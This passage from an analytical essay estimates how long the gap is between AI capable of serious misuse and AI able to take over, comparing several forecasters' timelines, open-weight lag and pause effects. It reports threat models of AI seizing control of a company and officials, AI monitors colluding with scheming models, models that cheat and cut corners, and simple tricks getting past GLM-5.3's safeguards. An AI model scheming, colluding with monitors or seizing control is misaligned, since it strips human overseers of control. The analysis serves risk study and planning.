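Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the feedback loop itself. In a discussion with Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Since 2029 begins 2.3 years after September 2026, these are also their probabilities of an interval that short.

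Erdil accepts that better AI can make better use of a fixed stock of chips and data. But he doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that this feedback loop would continue through many orders of magnitude and produce something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow. He expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once that happens.

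Patel describes Kokotajlo as expecting superintelligence in 2027, but Kokotajlo's stated probabilities fit a median in 2028 slightly better. He gives only a little over 50% to automated research in 2027, and superintelligence would still have to follow before the year ended. If his median is 2028, his median interval is between 1.3 and 2.3 years.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, about 14 years after September 2026. Full automation probably comes later than AI that beats every expert, so 14 years is likely an upper limit on his median interval. The lower limit is 2.3 years, since he thinks AI that beats every expert probably won't arrive before 2029.

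The two men agree that the difference between 20% and 50% is not huge and that either figure calls for serious planning. But that difference puts their medians as much as twelve years apart, which makes their disagreement about the next few years look much larger than it is. Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

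### AI as a normal technology

The longest estimates come from people who doubt that takeoff is the right way to think about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to unfold over decades. They also argue that no threshold of ability would lead to sudden effects, so AGI is not a milestone.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the spread of those products. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, language models are the invention and an AI code editor is a product. The product spreads as individuals begin to make simple apps with it, and people later adapt their habits to what it makes possible. Each stage takes time, and the gap between models and products is large, so a model's test results don't establish that anybody will find it useful.

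If "decades" means at least two, the interval from September 2026 is twenty years or more. This figure is looser than the others because the interval ends with a transformed economy, not with AI able to disempower humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor think existing institutions can keep AI under control, so on their view AI might never cross the takeover threshold.

Slow adoption delays the two thresholds by different amounts. A criminal group can use a new model for hacking on the day it comes out, while hospitals and power companies may need years to change how they work. If takeover requires AI to run much of the economy, slow adoption lengthens the interval and makes misuse the more pressing danger. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy, making society more resilient. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

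However, takeover may not require wide adoption. In *AI 2027*, the AI first gains control of one company and then of the officials who rely on its advice, while most of the economy has barely begun to change. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens writes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong in expecting the labor market to be recognizable in 2035, but that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Slow change in the labor market is therefore only weak evidence of a long interval.

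Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, takes a position between these views. His July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, imagines how AI could go badly wrong over the next decade or so. He says not to take 2030 literally, since the year could also be 2035 or 2040. He gives no probabilities for these dates, which are about 4, 9 and 14 years after September 2026.

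Barak can't rule out something like *AI 2027*, but finds it less likely than he once might have. Today's models cheat, cut corners and go too far in pursuing a task, but their failures are usually related to the task, which he calls "bounded misalignment". A model that secretly pursued its own goals would be much more dangerous, because the AIs monitoring it might collude with it. As long as misalignment stays bounded, developers can use strong models to monitor other strong models. He sees no sign that current models are scheming, even though they can clearly carry out long plans. He points to an AI that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, using a chain of reasoning whose summary ran to 125 pages.

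If he is right, monitoring can raise the level of ability an AI needs to take over, which lengthens the interval. He admits that more capable models might scheme, and monitoring would then fail when it was most needed.

Barak also expects the yearly risk of misuse to change during the interval. In cybersecurity, he thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, by making secure code cheap and giving small organisations round-the-clock protection. Attackers may have the advantage at first because they adopt new tools sooner. He is less sure about biology. Open-weight models keep improving, so refusals by AI companies can only delay misuse while vaccines, virus detection and screening of DNA orders improve. A long interval might therefore add little risk from cyberattacks but a lot from pathogens.

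### The intervals side by side

| Forecaster | Finishing line | Date or probability given | Interval from September 2026 (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | December 2027 | 1.3 years |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | One in three by November 2027, without slowing | One-in-three chance of 1.2 years or less |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Median below 2.3 years |
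| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | At most 3.3 to 4.3 years |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | One-in-five chance of 2.3 years or less |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | About 14 years |
| Barak | AI has gone very badly | 2030, 2035 or 2040, as illustrations | About 4, 9 or 14 years |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI has transformed the economy | Decades | 20 years or more |

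### How fast the physical world would change

Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI give very early dates for AGI but very late dates for AI transforming the physical world. To compare such views, she imagines that in mid-2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, those fields would make in each calendar year.

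On the fast view, automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, but then makes centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI can speed up its own development only if it also automates chip factories, power plants and the rest of its supply chain. The world still becomes unrecognizable within years, and people see physical signs of the change before AI can do all of science. Others expect no takeoff, because they think automated science would only make research modestly faster or keep it from slowing down.

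If takeover depends on new physical technology that people would need Y years to develop, and AI makes progress m times as fast, the wait after mid-2028 is Y ÷ m years. The table assumes that Y is 50. Both this number and the values of m are invented.

| View | Speed compared with the human pace | Wait after mid-2028 | Interval from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 100 times | 6 months | 2.3 years |
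| Slow takeoff | 10 times | 5 years | 6.8 years |
| No takeoff | 1.5 times | 33 years | 35 years |

All three rows have the same AI arriving on the same date, yet the intervals differ by decades.

Cotra argues that the speed of physical progress also affects how much advantage a lead in AI gives. If a six-month lead brings weapons centuries ahead, whoever controls the leading AI could probably impose their will on everyone else. A misaligned AI could do the same. If physical progress is slow, rivals have time to catch up and defenders to respond.

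This point explains why Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the short forecasts better than it explains why Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo. Erdil mainly doubts an earlier step, that AI can improve its own software so quickly. The point also matters less to anyone who thinks AI could take over with existing technology, by hacking, persuading and hiring people.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Group forecasts can correct for individual quirks, but they usually cover one milestone at a time. Todd took part in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and compared forecasts by the panel and others with about 18 months of actual progress. The questions he discusses are about test scores, task length, revenue and use at work. The answers show how well people predict the pace of AI, but they don't give the time between AI that can cause serious harm and AI that could take over.

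| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
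| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| An unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standard | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Solved in September 2026 |

Todd expected faster AI progress than most of the panel on both tests, so the typical forecast was even further off. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months.

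He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, which means low scores can climb much sooner than expected.

One could shorten the long forecasts in proportion to these errors. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to take more than four years to reach a level on FrontierMath that it nearly reached in 13 months, about four times as fast. Dividing Erdil's 14 years by four would give an interval of three and a half years.

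That correction would go too far, because the largest errors were on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Forecasters did much better on AI's effects in the wider world. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and their errors on revenue and use at work were modest. Full automation depends heavily on those slower changes, so Erdil's date could still be right even though people with similar views were badly wrong about benchmarks.

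The record also covers only 18 months, a period of unusually fast progress in which anyone who leaned towards early dates would look good, whatever their reasons. Kokotajlo has a somewhat longer record. In August 2021 he predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, broad controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though *AI 2027* acknowledges that he got many other things wrong.

Forecasters' record favours the shorter forecasts when the endpoint depends mainly on AI research, which has many measurable results. In that case, an interval of about one to four years is easier to defend than Erdil's 14 years. The record gives much less support to short forecasts for AI that runs its own factories and power stations, because forecasters have not underestimated the pace of such changes by nearly as much.

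## How much the answer moves with the definitions

Estimates of the interval differ because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and because they measure between different events. Filling in a grid of definitions with one forecaster's dates at a time separates these two effects. With dates from a forecaster who expects fast progress, the interval ranges from zero to about five years, depending on the definitions. Keeping the same definitions but switching to a forecaster who expects slow progress can lengthen the interval by as much as twelve years, or by more than forty if takeover requires AI that can survive without people.

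### The grid

The fast dates come from the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can do all AI research to arrive in 2027, so the grid uses mid-2027. For all expert cognitive work, it uses the end of 2027, the middle of their range. Kokotajlo's probabilities fit a median of 2028 for superintelligence, so the grid uses mid-2028. The only date for physical self-sufficiency comes from a scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

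Two of the four start dates are in the past: Anthropic's precautionary safeguards of May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results of April 2026. Nobody has forecast when a trial will show that AI greatly helps novices. The closest substitute is July 2027, when a model in the *AI 2027* scenario could guide amateurs through designing a biological weapon. There is no date for AI help with novel weapons.

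The intervals, in years, are calculated from these dates.

| Start of the interval | All AI research, mid-2027 | All expert cognitive work, end of 2027 | Superintelligence, mid-2028 | Physical self-sufficiency, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary safeguards, May 2025 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Strong cyber capability, April 2026 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Large uplift for novices, July 2027 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
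| Help with novel weapons | – | – | – | – |

The last row does have upper limits. Anthropic judged in November 2026 that its newest model could not yet give this kind of help. If that is right, and no other company's model is ahead, the interval is at most 0.6 years to the first finishing line and 1.1 years to the second.

The slow dates come from two people, because neither covers the whole grid. Ege Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation serves as an upper limit for the second column. Timothy B. Lee's median estimate of fifty years until self-sufficient AI gives a date of about 2076 for the last column.

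| Start of the interval | All AI research | All expert cognitive work, by 2040 | Superintelligence | Physical self-sufficiency, about 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary safeguards, May 2025 | – | Up to 15 | – | About 51 |
| Strong cyber capability, April 2026 | – | Up to 14 | – | About 50 |
| Large uplift for novices | – | – | – | – |
| Help with novel weapons | – | – | – | – |

Erdil's one-in-five chance that AI will beat every human expert before 2029 puts his median interval from April 2026 above 2.7 years.

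### Definitions or forecasters?

Under the fast dates, the choice of end point affects the interval more than the choice of start. Moving the start from May 2025 to April 2026 shortens the interval in every column by 0.9 years. Moving the end point from AI research to physical self-sufficiency lengthens the interval in every row by three years. Even without the speculative novice date, the longest interval in the fast grid is about four times the shortest.

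Other forecasters' answers also depend heavily on how the endpoint is defined. Cotra's April 2026 medians for AI research parity and AI production parity are more than two years apart. Lee's answer would fall sharply under a weaker definition, because in his debate with Cotra he thought AI could run a society by directing willing people a decade or more before robots could replace those people affordably.

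In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. AI that matches the best experts in every field would follow by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Counted from April 2026, the first forecast implies an interval of nine months to two and a half years, while the second allows up to four or five years.

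With the definitions fixed, the answer still varies widely between forecasters. The gap from strong cyber capability to all expert cognitive work is 1.7 years on the fast dates and up to 14 on Erdil's. The gap from strong cyber capability to physical self-sufficiency is 4.2 years on the fast dates and about 50 on Lee's. Disagreement about the pace of AI therefore affects the answer more than the definitions do, at least between forecasters this far apart.

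Among people who share a general outlook, though, the choice of finishing line matters more than the model's settings. The most important difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's takeoff forecasts has been how quickly they expect AI's research taste to improve. Using Lifland's value for this setting in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75, according to the AI Futures Project. That nine-month change is small next to the three years between the first and last columns of the fast grid. Two people who both expect automated AI research soon would do better to settle which finishing line they mean before they argue about settings.

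Some apparent disagreements about pace are partly about definitions. In an earlier forecast, Cotra counted AI research as fully automated if firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a cut-off she calls arbitrary. Greenblatt uses the same phrase with a cut-off of about 5%. The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo also looks larger in the grid than it is, partly because Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation.

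Forecasts also change quickly even when the definitions stay the same. Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Each shift is larger than the effect of starting the interval in May 2025 instead of April 2026. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt nearly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, from around 15%. An estimate of the interval is therefore hard to use without the date of the forecast behind it.

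### When the interval is zero or negative

The zero in the fast grid comes from pairing a strict definition of the start with a loose definition of the end. The start requires an AI that could replace the rare specialists needed for novel weapons, which would take expertise close to the top of a difficult science. The end requires an AI at the top of a different science, AI research, where experiments run on computers and results are often easy to check. Either could come first. If AI research were fully automated in July 2027 and AI first gave serious help with novel weapons that October, the interval would be minus three months.

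Stricter finishing lines mostly rule out a negative interval. AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would also match weapons specialists, unless its developer had deliberately kept that knowledge out of its training. The interval between AI that can advise on new weapons and AI that meets this standard should therefore be zero or more.

If the harm threshold depends on proof, a government that waits for a positive trial before it prepares for takeover could still wait too long. The results of the 2025 laboratory trial came out the following year, and on the fast dates, AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence in about a year. Scientists could begin a trial with a model that is far from able to take over and publish the results after a successor has become able to do so.

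Large negative intervals usually come from combining forecasts by groups with very different expectations of AI progress. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only 11% of novices to succeed with AI's help in 2030. Suppose the harm threshold is 25% and AI reaches it in early 2031. The fast forecast has AI matching every top expert at cognitive work by the end of 2027, so the interval is minus three years. But anyone who expects such fast progress should also expect AI to teach laboratory work well before 2031. *AI 2027* applies one view of progress to both thresholds, and its model that can help amateurs arrives five months before superintelligence.

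In a calculation of accumulated misuse risk, a negative interval counts as zero years. But criminals can do a lot of damage beforehand with models that fail the strictest test, so a calculation of total misuse risk needs one of the earlier starts, with a yearly risk appropriate to that start.

### When many people have the dangerous capability

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their most capable models with filters and access rules. The interval could instead start when people can get the same abilities without those restrictions. Open-weight models are the most obvious route, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back.

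*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the general lag on an index of many benchmarks. It counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as well as each open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out a month earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. AI companies may have had equally good models in private before releasing them, which would make the lag behind the true frontier longer.

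The lag in hacking appears to be somewhat longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the better model, GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older on the simulated company network, which Mythos Preview had taken over completely in some attempts. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain long tasks.

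A stronger model, GLM-5.3, followed in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares it with closed models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 162 and 165. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

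Anthropic sees a shorter gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is good at building complete attacks without human help. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3. But other researchers have also found the model dangerous. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study fixes that the makers of Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the original flaws from these fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. Anyone who loaded a malicious page could lose files and saved passwords. The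 attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

On Anthropic's reading, strong cyber capability became widely available in August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview. Counting Epoch AI's lag from April puts wide availability in October or November. The table shows how many years of the interval would remain after each date.

| Finishing line | From Mythos Preview, April 2026 | From August 2026 | From November 2026 |
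|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research, fast dates | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| All expert cognitive work, fast dates | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Superintelligence, fast dates | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Physical self-sufficiency, fast dates | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| All expert cognitive work, Erdil | Up to 14 | Up to 14 | Up to 14 |

The lag is between a quarter and half as long as the shortest interval, but very short compared with Erdil's. Restricting access to the best models for those few months therefore protects the public for a large part of the wait if takeover is one or two years away, but only a small part if it is many years away.

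None of these measurements covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. The biological lag could be longer, since a developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. It could also be shorter, because AISI measured the larger gap on long attacks that a model has to carry out alone, and a biologist who only wants advice doesn't need a model that can work alone. If the lag were three to seven months, the help Anthropic judged possible in September 2026 would be widely available between December 2026 and April 2027. On the fast dates, that would leave 9 to 13 months before AI can do all expert cognitive work.

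The lag may also change. Companies whose AI speeds up their research could lengthen it by pulling further ahead or by keeping their best models for internal use. Theft would shorten it. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

### Falling costs

Wide availability also depends on price. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. These figures use advertised prices, so part of the difference may reflect the companies' markups. Harder tasks may not get cheaper as quickly.

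A harm threshold defined for attackers with small budgets comes later than one defined for governments and rich criminals, and the gap closes as prices fall. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost about $100,000 in July 2026. If we assume for illustration that the cost of such work falls tenfold a year, it would be $10,000 in July 2027 and $1,000 in July 2028. Under the fast forecasts, superintelligence would arrive at about the time the cost reaches $1,000. Under Erdil's forecast, people could have cheap access to this capability for many years before AI could do all expert cognitive work.

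### How a pause changes the interval

Most of the short forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is conditional on this, and so are the AI Futures Project's dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the project's earlier documents implied an allowance for possible slowdowns, but that in practice they had thought little about it and some of them had made no such allowance. Since then, all their forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. For anyone who expects a slowdown, the intervals in the fast grid are too short.

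A pause that came before both thresholds would delay both and leave the interval about the same. On several definitions AI has already crossed the harm threshold, so a pause now would delay only takeover. If the pause lasts P years, and progress continues during it at a fraction s of the normal speed, then

new interval = old interval + P × (1 − s)

A complete halt has an s of zero, so it adds its full length to the interval. Christiano's proposal, a pause on better training algorithms, would let companies keep adding chips. At the March 2025 rates, with training computation growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, chips account for about 58% of growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. A one-year pause on algorithms would lengthen the interval by about five months. If better algorithms have since doubled the overall pace, chips account for only 29%,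 and the same pause would add eight or nine months. Companies might make up some of that time later by using the chips they had accumulated.

It also matters who pauses. If only the leading companies stopped, developers behind them who continued at their usual speed would catch up within roughly three to seven months. A year-long pause by the leaders alone would therefore delay the first AI able to take over by months. The delay could be longer if the followers depend on learning from the leaders' models. The followers' ability to catch up is one reason for Lifland and colleagues to want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Erdil, in the discussion hosted by Patel, thinks it is too early to pause.

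A pause would allow more time for misuse. Open-weight models already released would remain available, and people would keep finding new uses for them. On the fast dates, about 1.1 years remain between November 2026 and AI that can do all expert cognitive work. A complete one-year halt would extend that to 2.1 years. With the invented misuse risk of 1% a year, the accumulated risk would rise from 1.1% to 2.1%. A pause is still worthwhile on these numbers if the extra year reduces the risk of takeover by more than one percentage point, since takeover would be far worse than most misuse.

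### How defences change the interval

Better defences can delay either threshold, so they can make the interval longer or shorter. If the harm threshold is the point at which an attacker can actually cause a disaster, screening DNA orders or repairing software delays it. If nothing else changes, this shortens the interval, although the world is safer. Monitoring AI inside companies and protecting it from theft delay the takeover threshold, which makes the interval longer.

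Some measures delay both serious harm and takeover. If more secure software delayed catastrophic cyberattacks by a year and takeover by six months, the interval would shrink by six months. A shorter interval is therefore not always worse. If the harm threshold is instead a score on a test of the model, defences lower the yearly risk of misuse without changing the date the threshold is reached.

Even after AI has crossed the harm threshold, better defences could raise the threshold above what AI can do, so that the crossing lies in the future again. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If defenders can repair such flaws faster than attackers find new ones, a model that was dangerous in April 2026 may be much less so a year later. The Firefox experiment shows how hard this is, because publishing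 a repair gives an AI enough information to build an attack. Each repair therefore briefly increases the danger to everyone who hasn't yet received it. Ament and colleagues needed only an open-weight model to exploit the delay between a repair's publication and its delivery, so software makers would have to deliver repairs much faster for defenders to benefit fully from finding flaws first.
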